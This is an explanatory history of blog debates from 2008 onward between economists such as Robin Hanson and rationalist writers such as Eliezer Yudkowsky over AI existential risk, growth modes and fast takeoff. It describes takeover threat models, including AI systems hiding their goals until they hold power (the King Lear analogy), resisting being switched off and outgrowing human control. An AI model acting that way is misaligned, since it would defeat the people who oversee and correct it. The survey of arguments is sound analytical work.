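# Blog exchanges between economists and rationalist writers over AI existential risk, 2008 to 2026

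## The writers, the blogs and the terms they shared

Since 2008, a few economists who blog and a few writers who fear an AI catastrophe have argued in public over whether AI could destroy humanity or permanently take control of its future. They disagree about how quickly that might happen, how anyone could know in advance, and whether governments or companies should slow the technology down. The argument started on a blog shared by the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Most of it took place on personal blogs, where writers often replied to each other by name within days.

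### The writers

Hanson is an associate professor of economics at George Mason University in Virginia and still writes that first blog, Overcoming Bias. Three more of the economists, Tyler Cowen, Alex Tabarrok and Bryan Caplan, also teach there. Cowen and Tabarrok have run Marginal Revolution since August 2003, with new posts every day. Caplan wrote for the group blog EconLog from 2005 to 2022 and then moved to a new blog, Bet On It, named after his habit of making public bets. He argues there that such bets force people to turn vague talk into precise statements and show how far two people disagree. He put his record at that point at 23 wins out of 23.

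Noah Smith, who writes Noahpinion, is the only one of the five economists from outside the economics department where the other four work. He earned a doctorate at the University of Michigan, taught finance at Stony Brook University and wrote a column for Bloomberg until late 2021. In *So, what is Noahpinion anyway?*, he calls his blog "techno-optimist", meaning that new technology matters more than most people realise and usually improves human life. Because the other four share a department, their views are a poor guide to what economists in general think about AI.

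Readers usually call the writers on the other side rationalists. The word refers to a community that formed around the site LessWrong, whose members try to reason in explicit probabilities and correct for known mental biases. Yudkowsky founded LessWrong and is a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes under a pen name, started the blog Slate Star Codex in 2013 and its successor, Astral Codex Ten, in 2021. Zvi Mowshowitz, a former professional player of the card game Magic: The Gathering, writes the blog Don't Worry About the Vase and often answers other people's posts at length, passage by passage.

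Paul Christiano has been the most directly involved in building AI systems. MATS's *Paul Christiano*, a short profile in his own words, records that he led the OpenAI team that worked on making language models follow their makers' intentions. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and went on to advise the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The OpenAI Foundation has since announced that he is joining its board.

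### One blog, then several

Overcoming Bias began in November 2006 as a group blog about how to bring beliefs closer to reality. According to its *About* page, it had a few dozen authors, but Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote most of the posts. For more than two years, anyone who followed one of them there also came across the other's posts. Their debate over AI ran on the blog in late 2008, in 55 posts. MIRI later republished it as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), a book of over 700 pages that includes a selection of the comments and some later material.

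The split came a few weeks after the debate ended. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *history of less wrong*, Yudkowsky's old posts became the seed material for LessWrong in February 2009, and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog. The EA Forum's account dates the founding of LessWrong to early March. Alexander wrote for LessWrong before he had a blog of his own. Around 2013 he and other prominent contributors left for sites where they could write without asking whether a subject suited LessWrong. Overcoming Bias gained writers in 2012, when Hanson took on three co-bloggers so that he would have time to write a book. One of them was Carl Shulman, who had written two guest posts in the 2008 debate.

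The two groups shared readers, habits and much of their slang, and the labels "economist" and "rationalist" fit some people badly. When the journalist Ezra Klein asked Cowen about the rationality community in a 2017 interview, Klein listed Hanson and, on some days, Caplan among its members. Cowen replied that he enjoyed reading these people but that the movement was another kind of religion. In the quarrel that followed, the community's warmest defender was Caplan, an economist, who said its views were more likely to be true than those of any other community he knew. He made two exceptions, one of which was its openness to what he called science-fiction scenarios, including hostile AI. Hanson, his friend and colleague, criticized him for that on Twitter.

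James Miller is the hardest of the writers to label as either an economist or a rationalist. Smith College lists him as a professor of economics with a doctorate from the University of Chicago who works on game theory and on law and economics. His guest post for the 2008 debate, *Billion Dollar Bots*, made an economic argument for fearing AI. Miller supposed that a group with $300 million would rent off-peak computing power instead of buying a machine. If it needed only 1,000 hours to prove that it had built a thinking program, it could use roughly $3 billion worth of hardware for that time. The first such program would therefore arrive early, while it was still slow and very expensive. Everyone would then expect the price to fall, and governments would spend trillions trying to get there first.

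Miller then applied the prisoner's dilemma, a standard case in game theory in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both would prefer that neither defected. He argued that the US and Chinese militaries might both want a slow and careful effort, yet each would gain by taking large risks with safety if that raised its chance of winning. He hoped the American lead would be so large that China would not try, but doubted that humanity would be so lucky.

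Fifteen years later, in *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?*, Miller (2023) put humanity's chance of survival at 10 to 40 percent. He again argued partly from game theory, this time applying it to companies as well as governments.

### The vocabulary

*Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. *Alignment* means making an AI system pursue the goals that its makers or users intend. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. The second half of that definition covers several of the disputed scenarios, in which people survive but are no longer in charge of anything.

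*Takeoff* is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level. A fast takeoff lasts days to months, and a slow one lasts years or more. Hanson and Yudkowsky also used *foom* for a fast takeoff that starts inside one project. The mechanism they had in mind was recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves the process that makes AI systems better, so each gain helps produce the next.

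In 2008 people mostly wrote "friendly" where they would now write "aligned". On 16 November 2008 Hanson posted a list of factors that decide how far the best competitor in a market pulls ahead of the rest, and he described an innovation that let one competitor dominate the others as "unfriendly". Yudkowsky objected in the comments that he used the word for what a mind ultimately values and how it ends up behaving, so a mind more powerful than all others could still be friendly if it left people alone. Hanson apologised and reworded the sentence, which settled the misunderstanding more easily than most later ones. The comments, which Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint, show that Yudkowsky then accepted every factor on the list and proposed several more.

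A *reference class is* the set of past cases from which someone takes a starting probability for a new case. Much of the argument between the two groups is about which set to use. In the 2017 quarrel, Caplan held that weird and unprecedented events sometimes happen, but that any particular one deserves a microscopic starting probability. He was in effect using the class of all strange predictions, nearly all of which fail. Hanson answered that calling a scenario weird only repeats that it seems unlikely, and that over a long enough period almost everything in technology is unprecedented. He was in effect using the class of new technologies, many of which do arrive. Because they were using different sets of past cases, neither could refute the other by pointing to the record.

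A person's *crux* is a point of disagreement that would change their conclusion if they changed their mind about it. Two people can argue for years about something that is a crux for neither of them. For instance, if Caplan came to think that AI progress would be fast but still gave hostile AI a microscopic probability, then the speed of progress was not his crux.

*P(doom)* is a person's stated probability that AI will cause extinction or a comparable catastrophe. People define it differently, and often don't define it at all. Some count only extinction, while others include permanent loss of control. Some mean "ever", some mean "by 2100", and some mean "given that AGI arrives". Miller's figure is a chance of survival, which implies a P(doom) of 60 to 90 percent if he would count every outcome short of extinction as a success. *Why so little AI risk on rationalist-adjacent blogs?*, a 2022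 survey of the writers on Alexander's list of recommended blogs, met a similar problem. It was meant to sort the bloggers by a claim that specified a time span and a threshold of harm, but it used a vaguer claim because hardly any of them had been that specific.

### The argument in four premises

The case for an AI catastrophe comes in many versions. Most of them share four premises:

1. People will build AI systems that surpass them at most intellectual work.
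2. The goals of those systems will differ from ours.
3. The systems will gain decisive power, so that no human institution could stop them.
4. We will be unable to correct them, either because we fail to notice the difference in goals or because we notice too late.

If all four hold, the systems' goals determine the future. Miller's 2023 paper covers most of this material and is useful because it prints objections next to the claims.

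Miller bases the first premise on competition. A company that stops its research gives its rivals an advantage, so companies continue even if they believe the result could be lethal. Each can reason that if the technology is unsafe, somebody else will cause the disaster a few months later anyway.

The second premise rests on the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a system of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal, including a pointless one such as making as many paperclips as possible. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson accepts that such a mind is possible but doubts that anyone would get one by training on human writing. He argues that intelligence and decent values tend to come together and that separating them takes effort. *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?* answers that resemblance to humans could be harmful as well as helpful, because a more human mind might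 want to torture people, while a paperclip maximiser has no interest in doing so. The paper also points out that training can miss its target. Evolution, for example, selected humans for reproduction, but humans now have fewer children than they could afford.

The third premise contains two claims that people often confuse, one about motive and one about ability. The claim about motive is that whatever a system's goal, it will usually achieve more of it if it has more resources and is not switched off, an idea known as instrumental convergence. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told Miller on Twitter that AI assistants would not want to take over unless someone built that drive into them. Aaronson thinks it plausible that powerful AI will remain a set of tools with no plans. Miller replies that systems which act on their own will outperform tools, so an arms race will select for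 them. The claim about ability needs separate support, because a motive to take over does not show that a system could do so.

Miller uses *King Lear* to discuss the fourth premise. Lear divides his kingdom according to his daughters' declarations of love, and two of the daughters lie. They know what he wants to hear, and their conduct changes only once they hold power over him, which is the one situation he cannot safely test beforehand. Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute was more hopeful. He wrote that unless takeoff is fast, there will be many agents of comparable power, tied into the existing economy and able to coordinate against a dangerous one. Miller worries that by the time a warning came, armies and hospitals would depend on their AI too much to disconnect it.

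The probability of the conclusion is the product of the probabilities of the four premises, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones hold. Someone who gives each premise 80 percent arrives at 41 percent for the conclusion, while someone who gives each 50 percent arrives at about 6 percent. People who differ only moderately on each premise can therefore reach very different estimates. The multiplication can also mislead, because a premise may come true in more than one way, and an objection to one way does not rule out the others.

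The third premise is the clearest case. In 2008 Hanson argued against it from the history of economic growth, denying that one project could outrun the rest of the world, while Yudkowsky defended it with an argument from recursive self-improvement. Christiano later described a second route, in which people hand over control gradually and no single project pulls ahead. Hanson's 2008 argument, even if correct, does not rule out this route, so he answered it separately with the economics of the principal-agent problem, the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you, and knows more than you, to serve your interests. That reply also bears on the second and fourth premises, because people have long experience of employing agents whose goals differ from their own.

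Other objections don't dispute the four premises. In March 2023 Cowen appealed to radical uncertainty to question whether anyone can put useful probabilities on the chain, and his demand for a published model is about how people should present it. A person can also accept all four premises and still think that a pause in AI development would make matters worse. More recently, Hanson expects the minds of the far future to have values unlike ours whatever we do, but he disputes that this amounts to a catastrophe. He is rejecting a fifth premise, which the usual list leaves out because most people take it for granted.

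### The exchanges

In the table below, an exchange is a post that directly answers another post or argument. Essays that only share a subject do not count, nor do passing opinions. The table includes the 2011 debate, which was held in person, because it continued a written argument between the same two people and has a transcript.

The LessWrong Wiki's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* lists the takeoff posts from 2008 to 2017. There was less direct engagement afterwards than these writers' reputations might suggest. As late as February 2022, Cowen wrote that the subject of rogue AI "makes my head hurt" because it is so complicated, and that he thought nuclear war was a far greater danger. Mowshowitz wrote in 2017 that AGI would by default wipe out all value in the universe, yet the 2022 survey lists him among the bloggers who agreed about the danger but seldom wrote about it. A reader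 commented under *Why so little AI risk on rationalist-adjacent blogs?* that Cowen states strong positions but almost never answers comments, and that anyone who wanted a real back-and-forth should look for it in live conversation. This is one reader's impression, but Cowen's critics ran into the same difficulty a year later, when the argument resumed in earnest.

| Date | Participants | Question at issue |
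|---|---|---|
| November–December 2008 | Hanson and Yudkowsky; guest posts by Shulman and Miller | Could one AI project improve itself fast enough to outgrow the rest of the world? |
| June 2011 | Hanson and Yudkowsky, in person at the trading firm Jane Street Capital | The same question |
| 2014 | Hanson, answering the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* | Does the book make a better case for a fast takeoff? |
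| 2017 | Yudkowsky and Hanson | Is AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the game of Go, evidence for a fast takeoff? |
| 2017 | Cowen, Caplan, Hanson, Smith and Mowshowitz | Are rationalists overconfident, and do strange scenarios deserve tiny starting probabilities? |
| 2017–2026 | Caplan and Yudkowsky, later others | Can bets and market prices reveal what people believe about AI risk? |
| 2019–2021 | Christiano and Hanson, with others | Could people lose control gradually, and does principal-agent theory suggest otherwise? |
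| March 2023 | Cowen; replies by Alexander and Mowshowitz | If nobody can foresee the outcome, what follows for action? |
| From April 2023 | Cowen and Mowshowitz, among others | Should the case for AI risk exist as a formal, published model? |
| From 2023 | Hanson and his critics | Are AI systems our descendants, and should we mind if their values differ from ours? |
| 2023–2026 | Cowen, Yudkowsky, Mowshowitz and others | Should AI development pause? |

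## Hanson's 2008 case from economic growth

On 12 November 2008, Hanson asked readers of Overcoming Bias to imagine being venture capitalists reading a business plan from a company called UberTool. The company has found tools that help to improve one another. It plans to spend millions improving them, keep the main improvements to itself, and reveal itself only when its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. A prize that large might justify investing even if the chance of success were tiny, but Hanson asked what it would take to convince anyone that the chance was even that high.

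Hanson accepted that tools can improve tools, sometimes in a circle, and that a whole set can improve very quickly when the circle is short and the links are strong. But he thought these bursts usually run out. In the posts that he and Yudkowsky reprinted, he counted at most three in history that were large and lasting enough to change the growth rate of the world economy.

The nearest real case Hanson knew of was that of Douglas Engelbart, the computer pioneer who invented the mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. Engelbart understood the century's most powerful invention earlier than almost anyone, and he had a skilled team working on exactly the UberTool plan. But he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team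 dispersed without displacing much of anything.

Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have succeeded even if he had travelled forward in time to see modern software. He argued that a useful tool takes a few key insights and thousands of small ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of people who build and use the tool. Hanson asked why anyone should expect a small team of AIs, or a single AI, to improve itself until it took over the world, if nobody should have feared Engelbart's team.

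Yudkowsky agreed that UberTool would fail but rejected the comparison. He put the gain from tools like Engelbart's at perhaps 10 percent. Hanson asked whether he really believed modern tools made office workers only that much more productive than 1950s equipment would, even when their work was making better computer tools. Yudkowsky answered that only the part of a gain that goes into further gains matters. A mouse saves typing but doesn't help with the hard thinking. And if a firm produces only 1 percent of the progress it uses, a 50 percent improvement in its own research increases that progress by only half a percent. He argued that an AI that did the thinking itself would escape both limits.

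### Growth modes

By 2008, Hanson had been studying changes in the world's growth rate for ten years. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he fitted curves to estimates of world output since two million BC, most of which the economic historian Brad De Long had derived from population figures. Hanson found that the history was described well by a few long eras of steady doubling, which he called growth modes, each far faster than the one before. His preferred version has three modes: hunting (or foraging), farming and industry. He added the growth of the largest animal brains as an earlier mode for comparison.

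| Mode | Began to dominate | Doubling time | Times faster than the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 550 million BC | 34 million years | – |
| Hunting | 2 million BC | 224,000 years | 152 |
| Farming | about 4900 BC | 909 years | 246 |
| Industry | 2020 | 6.3 years | 144 |

Hanson extrapolated by assuming that the next jump would resemble an earlier one. Industry's doubling time of 6.3 years is about 329 weeks. Dividing that by 246 gives a new doubling time of 1.3 weeks, and dividing it by 144 gives 2.3 weeks. He called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

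The precision depends on a doubtful input, a doubling time of 6.3 years for the world economy. Hanson's model predicted this rate for when industry had fully taken over, around 2020, but nobody had observed it. When he wrote, output was doubling roughly every 15 years, and he attributed the gap to a slow transition still under way. The latest doubling took even longer, from 2000 to 2019, according to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation.

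Starting from a doubling time of 15 years, a speedup as large as the one from hunting to farming gives a new doubling time of about three weeks. A speedup as large as the one from farming to industry gives about three months, because using the slower 15-year figure for industry also reduces that speedup to a factor of about 61 (909 divided by 15). Starting from 19 years, the two results are four weeks and almost five months. The corrected figures are therefore consistent with "weeks to months" but not with a range of one to two weeks.

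Other choices widen the range further. The paper's alternative model splits industrialisation into two smaller steps and gives a range of 18 days to four years. *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a message Hanson posted in June 1998, had given a range of one month to four years.

The sample is also very small. It contains only two jumps between economic modes. A further comparison, between an economy and the size of animal brains, was one Hanson admitted was not direct. For the time before 10,000 BC, the series has just two population estimates. Hanson tested the method by giving his models only the data up to 1900. His preferred model predicted that output would grow 22-fold in the twentieth century, and the alternative predicted 35-fold. Output actually grew 37-fold. He concluded that the method was worse at dating a transition than at estimating the growth rate after it.

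There may not have been separate growth modes. Open Philanthropy describes the same history as growth that speeds up as the economy gets larger. If that is right, there may be no series of jumps to continue. A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, whose own paper uses many equations, thought the data were so bad that the mathematics might add little to a verbal argument.

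Hanson's confidence varied. In the May 2000 revision of his paper, he wrote that the economy "will likely see" a dramatic change within a century, but the version quoted in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* reads "could see". In June 2008 he estimated that output would double every week to every month in the next growth mode. That November he estimated a 25% to 50% chance that the earlier pattern would not continue.

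### Fast growth without a single winner

Hanson was predicting a rapid transition, since an economy that doubled every month would grow about 4,000-fold in a year. He agreed with Yudkowsky that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, that it would bring almost unprecedented impact and risk, and that some people should be working on how to make it friendly.

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about locality, or whether one team or system could outgrow the rest of the world combined. On 18 November Hanson estimated a less than 1 percent chance that a single hand-written AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. He took Yudkowsky's figure to be over 10 percent.

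Hanson's low figure depends partly on the size of innovations. The owner of a discovery could pull far ahead if it supplied most of the gain, but not if the gain were spread over thousands of discoveries. Yudkowsky replied that some insights make a range of problems easier at once, as calculus did, and that a programmer with such an insight into intelligence could gain a sudden advantage. Hanson accepted that insights like this exist, but thought the scope of insights probably followed something like a power law, with many narrow ones and a few very broad ones. That distribution allows for a rare, enormous insight, but neither of them estimated how rare.

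Hanson also thought that innovations and their benefits spread beyond the innovators. Rivals copy them, suppliers share in the profits, and common standards make a competitor's design easier to understand. Humans left chimpanzees far behind because useful genes rarely pass between species. Farmers and industrialists had much smaller leads over their neighbours, who could imitate them. Even Britain, where the Industrial Revolution began, only partly dominated the world. Hanson asked what new barrier would stop the next set of innovations from spreading.

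Yudkowsky answered that AI projects have too little in common for one to easily use another's improvements. People could not use them at all, he argued, because nobody can install a better algorithm in a human brain. If the AIs did trade with each other, they might reach their own compromise, take off together and leave humanity with nothing.

Hanson responded with extracts from his 1999 essay "Dreams of Autarky". He argued that people who think about the future keep imagining space colonies, factories and AIs that are far more self-sufficient than anything in a modern economy. Small isolated groups do become more capable over time, but small groups that trade do too, and they stay well ahead.

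This is a good reply to the idea that one AI will outgrow all the others. It is a much weaker reply to the possibility that AIs trade among themselves and leave people out. For that case, Hanson relied on law and custom, pointing out that most conflicts in our society take place within a system of peace and property, where winners rarely harm the losers much.

### Knowledge against design

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about what makes a mind capable. Hanson described the system in Yudkowsky's scenario as one whose capacity depends mainly on its "knowledge", broadly defined. If he was right, even a cleverly designed system must still acquire an enormous amount of content, much of which other people already have.

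Hanson and Yudkowsky argued over Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1980s. Eurisko worked by rules of thumb and could revise them, including the rules it used for revising rules. It became champion at a war game without having played a human before, but its improvements then tapered off. Lenat went on to Cyc, a project to give a computer a vast store of everyday knowledge. Yudkowsky thought that Lenat was wasting his life on Cyc and that Eurisko had stalled because it lacked the abstract insight that human minds have. Hanson complained that Yudkowsky had ignored Lenat's own explanation for the stall, which had led Lenat to build Cyc and which Hanson found "quite plausible".

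Yudkowsky's best argument for design was that chimpanzees cannot use science, a very powerful piece of content. Telling a chimpanzee to test its ideas by experiment achieves nothing, because it lacks the brain to use the advice. Hanson could explain the human lead over chimpanzees by the barrier between species, but that does not explain why the advice is useless to them. His more direct answer was that a system able to rewrite its own design might not have anything like the wisdom to rewrite it well.

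### Concepts with a track record

This disagreement rested on a dispute about method. Yudkowsky had contrasted "surface" comparisons with reasoning about deep causes. Hanson thought this was the wrong distinction, because every way of thinking about something leaves out details, and which ones to leave out depends on the question. He gave the example of a hammer. Someone who wants to know how hard it will strike needs its length and the weight of its head but can ignore its colour, which matters to someone who wants to hang it on a wall as decoration.

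Hanson chose to analyze a sudden increase in growth with the concepts economists use to study innovation, because thousands of researchers had spent decades trying them on other cases. Yudkowsky had developed most of his concepts himself, and few other people had applied them. Hanson thought Yudkowsky had to show why anyone should prefer Yudkowsky's concepts.

Yudkowsky objected that a trend is only as reliable as its causes. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, depended on engineers who thought at human speed. If minds that run a million times faster replace those engineers, we can infer little about future progress from the old rate. He added that putting brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI into one category comes close to assuming Hanson's conclusion. Hanson replied that everything is new at some point and that people always have to understand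 it using concepts learned from older things.

Hanson had already tested Yudkowsky's theory against history in June 2008. The theory gave special importance to changes in the process of improvement itself, such as writing and science, so Hanson expected those changes to line up with the great accelerations in human history. He thought they did not, because few early farmers could write, what people wrote did not help them farm, and scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without much effect. Yudkowsky replied that Hanson was reading too much into his views, and that he was interested in how fast designs and knowledge improve, which economic output measures badly. Hanson answered that if these ideas could not be connected to the historical record, he hoped they could be connected to other data.

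Yudkowsky did retract one claim, that economists treat discoveries as coming from outside their models and do not ask where they come from. He did so after Hanson and another commenter pointed him to research on endogenous growth, which tries to explain innovation as part of the economy.

### Emulations first

Hanson guessed that the first machines to match people would be whole brain emulations, or ems, computer simulations of particular human brains detailed enough to think and work as those people would. He agreed with most older AI researchers that a hand-written intelligence was many decades away. He estimated from trend projections that emulation would take two to six decades.

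In his post of 22 November, Hanson considered the business of developing and selling ems. He argued that nobody would fund a project with a 1 percent chance of success while it cost a trillion dollars, but that dozens of groups would try once the cost fell below a billion. He could not think of many ways to emulate a brain, so he doubted that the leader could be much more than a year ahead. The leader would spend that time making its em cheaper. It would start selling when an em cost less than the wages of some profession, even at the risk of leaks, because the revenue would be irresistible. Regulators and customers would need months or years to adjust. The owners might make trillions of dollars, and the world economy would move into a faster growth mode without anyone taking it over.

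Shulman answered the same day. Once an em engineer costs less than a human one, he argued, a project no longer has to recruit. It can copy its own engineers until it runs out of computers. In symbols:

ds/dt = h × e(s)

Here *s* is the stock of knowledge, counted in years of research, *h* is the amount of hardware, and *e* is the number of em researchers that one unit of hardware can run. More knowledge lets the same hardware run more ems, who add knowledge faster. Steady growth at a rate *g* requires *e* to equal *gs/h*. If efficiency improves much less than that, progress becomes very slow. If the project gets ten times as much hardware, research immediately goes ten times as fast. Shulman expected a government to seize the project and give it a large share of the country's server farms, so that many millions of ems would replace a few thousand people.

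Hanson called Shulman's argument "a basic economic confusion". He said that a firm using its own ems gives up the rent others would have paid for them, so the ems are not as cheap as Shulman supposed. If supplying yourself at cost were such an advantage, Hanson argued, firms would merge into giant conglomerates, but conglomerates usually do better when broken up. Miller added that a rival with good prospects could borrow whatever it needed to catch up. Shulman replied that a firm that sold the technology would lose sole control of the design, while one that kept it would earn far more from research than anyone else. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether a firm can sell the work of ems without revealing how to make them, which the exchange did not settle.

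Shulman also worried that copies of a few loyal people could form a cartel larger and more united than any in history, and that a state that controlled it could disarm everyone else. Hanson thought that commercial projects would choose whom to scan based on sanity and earning power, and noted that even twins fight. On 29 November he argued that any big technology can look like a total war, and that such a war "exists exactly when any substantial group believes it exists". He wanted to know why ems were different from other technologies, and asked people not to start a war by talking carelessly about one.

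In the same post, Hanson conceded that one group could become enormously rich if it made the last breakthrough in modelling brain cells when computers were already cheap. If the group also believed it was at war, it might turn the breakthrough into overwhelming military power. If scanning and modelling were ready before computers were cheap, ems would be expensive at first and would replace workers gradually as computer prices fell. The order in which these technologies mature is about as close to a crux as Hanson came in the debate over ems.

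Six days earlier, on 23 November, Shulman had argued that he faced a dilemma. Shulman expected competition to push the wages of ems down to subsistence. Each time a better-trained em appeared, owners would remove millions of copies of the older one from their hardware, killing them. If the ems resisted, the human owners would lose their property. If the owners could make them submit, a state could use the same methods to control an army of ems and rule the world.

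Hanson replied the next day that eviction did not require such extreme control. Many poor societies had accepted early death and vast inequality without being totalitarian. Owners could also replace old versions slowly, track hardware due for repossession, or promise retired ems a cheap, slow-running life. Shulman asked what probability he would give to a state with a six-month lead using such methods to take over the world. Hanson gave no number, but said that Shulman seemed to have a detailed model in mind and needed to convince people of it. Shulman said that he did have one, but that explaining it would take several more posts.

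Yudkowsky was less interested in ems, which he regarded as people running on different hardware. He wrote under Hanson's post that "any sufficiently slow FOOM is indistinguishable from an investment opportunity." Hanson agreed, and said that most fooms might then be slow enough to need no special concern for friendliness. He said anyone who expected a particular foom to be an exception had to give a positive argument for it.

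## Yudkowsky's 2008 case from recursive self-improvement

Hanson wanted a positive argument that one particular foom would be an exception. Yudkowsky gave his in a June 2008 post and a long series of posts that November and December, beginning with the origin of life.

Yudkowsky treats evolution and human thought as examples of an *optimisation process*, his term for anything that can hit small targets in a large space of possibilities. Randomly shuffling a car's atoms would almost never produce something that could carry you anywhere, so whatever produced the car did a great deal of optimisation. He measures optimisation in bits. A trillion random samples should turn up about one object with 40 bits of optimisation, because 2 to the power of 40 is roughly a trillion.

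### From the first replicator to science

Yudkowsky argued that for the universe's first nine billion years, no search built on its earlier results. A star that burned unusually long did not make the next star more likely to do the same. Then a molecule began to copy itself. If a molecule with a 1 in 10^30 chance of forming made ten billion copies of itself, anyone sampling the universe at random would be ten billion times as likely to find one.

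Yudkowsky thought the copying errors mattered far more than the number of copies. Some of the faulty copies were better at copying themselves, and further errors produced better ones still. He wrote that replacing several tons of the earliest life with a few modern cells would move evolution ahead by billions of years, even though the total mass of life would shrink. Hanson agreed with him about this history and did not want to argue over a difference in emphasis.

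Evolution improves organisms, but this rarely makes evolution itself work better. A better amoeba still goes through the same cycle of mutation, reproduction and selection. Sex was an exception, because it changed the cycle by recombining genes. Yudkowsky called the process that does the improving the *meta level* and the things it improves the *object level*.

Most animal brains added little to this search. What a cat learns is lost when the cat dies, and a beaver cannot work out how to build a beehive. Humans can design a huge range of things and pass on what they learn. A programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon, while evolution takes millions of years to produce a complex new design.

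Writing and science improved how people think, and discoveries made further discoveries easier, but the brain kept the same basic structure it had when people invented farming. Yudkowsky therefore called the brain a "protected" level. An AI that understood its own design and could rewrite it would have no protected level. He thought this would be a break from everything since the first replicator.

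He explained the effect with a wheelbarrow. If a labourer pushes it at a constant speed, the distance covered rises in a straight line. If its speed is proportional to the distance it has already covered, the distance grows exponentially:

dx/dt = c gives x = ct, but dx/dt = kx gives x = x₀e^(kt)

Here *x* is distance, *t* is time, *x₀* is the starting distance, and *c* and *k* are constants. Yudkowsky meant this only as a rough picture. He expected that an AI below some threshold would be too weak to improve itself much, and that one above it would foom. He argued that a smooth, slow takeoff would require the returns on self-improvement to fall within a narrow range, and he worked on the mathematics of this claim in later years.

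### Hanson's objection from history

Hanson called this theory "meta-level determinism". He took Yudkowsky to be ranking innovations by importance, with new optimisers such as human culture at the top, improvements to them such as sex and writing next, and everything else at the bottom. The largest accelerations in history should then correspond to the innovations at the top. Hanson had already argued that farming and industry did not fit this pattern, and he thought the fossil record gave the theory little support either. It showed five dramatic events between 3.8 and 0.6 billion years ago, of which perhaps two belonged to the middle rank and none to the top. He admitted that the record was too poor to show a strong match even if there was one.

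Yudkowsky protested that Hanson was overinterpreting him. He said a purely object-level innovation could be enormous if it made many others possible. He added that improvements to evolution itself would be rare even if they were powerful, because selection favours a change only if it helps its carriers within the next generation or two.

Hanson agreed that meta-level innovations might be larger than average, but he had already asked why a future change of this kind should cause a speedup if past ones had not. Yudkowsky answered that history shows what happens almost without recursion, so we should expect much more once recursion is added. This answer is consistent, but it means there can be little direct historical support for his theory.

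Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed less about the next growth rate than they first appeared to. Yudkowsky objected to forecasting that the economy would double every month regardless of whether the next big invention was a self-improving AI or a series of drugs that each added five IQ points. He could believe in a doubling time of about seven years for the drugs. Hanson replied that his estimate was unconditional, so it already allowed for uncertainty about which innovation would come next, and that neither of them had claimed it would be AGI.

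### Cascades, cycles, insight and recursion

Yudkowsky still had to explain why progress should come in a sudden burst. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, posted on 24 November, and in a sequel the next day, he listed several ways a steady process can produce a jump.

In a cascade, one development leads to a different one. Farming kept people in one place, which led to regular trade, then to records of debts, and then to writing. Farming also produced surpluses that could feed specialists. Yudkowsky thought one person who spent a lifetime on a subject advanced it far more than a hundred farmers who thought about it occasionally. Each step made the next more likely, so history could speed up even if nobody tried harder.

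A cycle feeds its output back into its input. Yudkowsky's example was the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built under a sports stand at the University of Chicago in 1942. Its behaviour depended on *k*, the average number of further fissions that each fission caused. With *k* below 1, the reaction died away. Fermi calculated that *k* would reach 1 between the 56th and 57th layers of the pile. After the team added the 57th layer and pulled out the control rods, *k* was 1.0006 and the intensity doubled every two minutes. If *k* had been 0.9994, the reaction would have died away. Fermi let the reactor run for 28 minutes, long enough for 14 doublings, or a 16,000-fold increase.

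Yudkowsky did not expect an AI to grow this smoothly, because a programmer cannot make the same improvement to the same line of code twice. But he thought one could still ask how many further improvements each improvement would set off on average.

Yudkowsky also listed broad insights like calculus, and he expected an AI's progress to jump once it could do AI theory for itself. Recursion goes further, because the system improves the abilities it uses to find improvements. He also included "magic", meaning that a smarter mind might find shortcuts that people cannot foresee, as Victorians could not foresee nanotechnology.

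Recursion does not guarantee a foom. Yudkowsky considered running an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, on its own code. If the first pass made the compiler 20 percent faster, it could search for more improvements in the same time. The second pass might bring the total gain to 24 percent and the third to 24.8 percent, but the total would never pass 25 percent. Each gain produces another only a fifth as large, so *k* is 0.2.

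One reader of *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* enjoyed the Fermi story but could not see what Hanson would dispute in it. The reader thought Hanson, with his established theory and definite prediction, was closer to Fermi than Yudkowsky, who was warning that theories can fail. Another reader answered that Fermi had a precise mechanism and tested it, whereas Hanson had drawn a rough line through a few historical events, and added that Yudkowsky had not produced a mathematical model either. Both complaints are fair. The reactor example shows that a small change in *k* can have an enormous effect, but it gives no reason to think that *k* for a self-improving AI will be above 1.

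### Better tools and a better designer

Yudkowsky used the same reasoning in his reply to the UberTool scenario, in which a company's tools would improve while its engineers' brains stayed the same. He wrote that there might have been cause for concern if each click of Engelbart's mouse had raised Engelbart's IQ by one point.

The statistician Olle Häggström was not sure this settled the matter. In *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate* (2013), he supposed that writing makes up 2 percent of the work of research, and the thinking inside an AI 90 percent. A better word processor can then save at most 2 percent of the work. Improving the AI's thinking also has a limit, because the other 10 percent, which includes building equipment and waiting for experiments, still has to happen. Even if the thinking took no time, research would go only ten times as fast.

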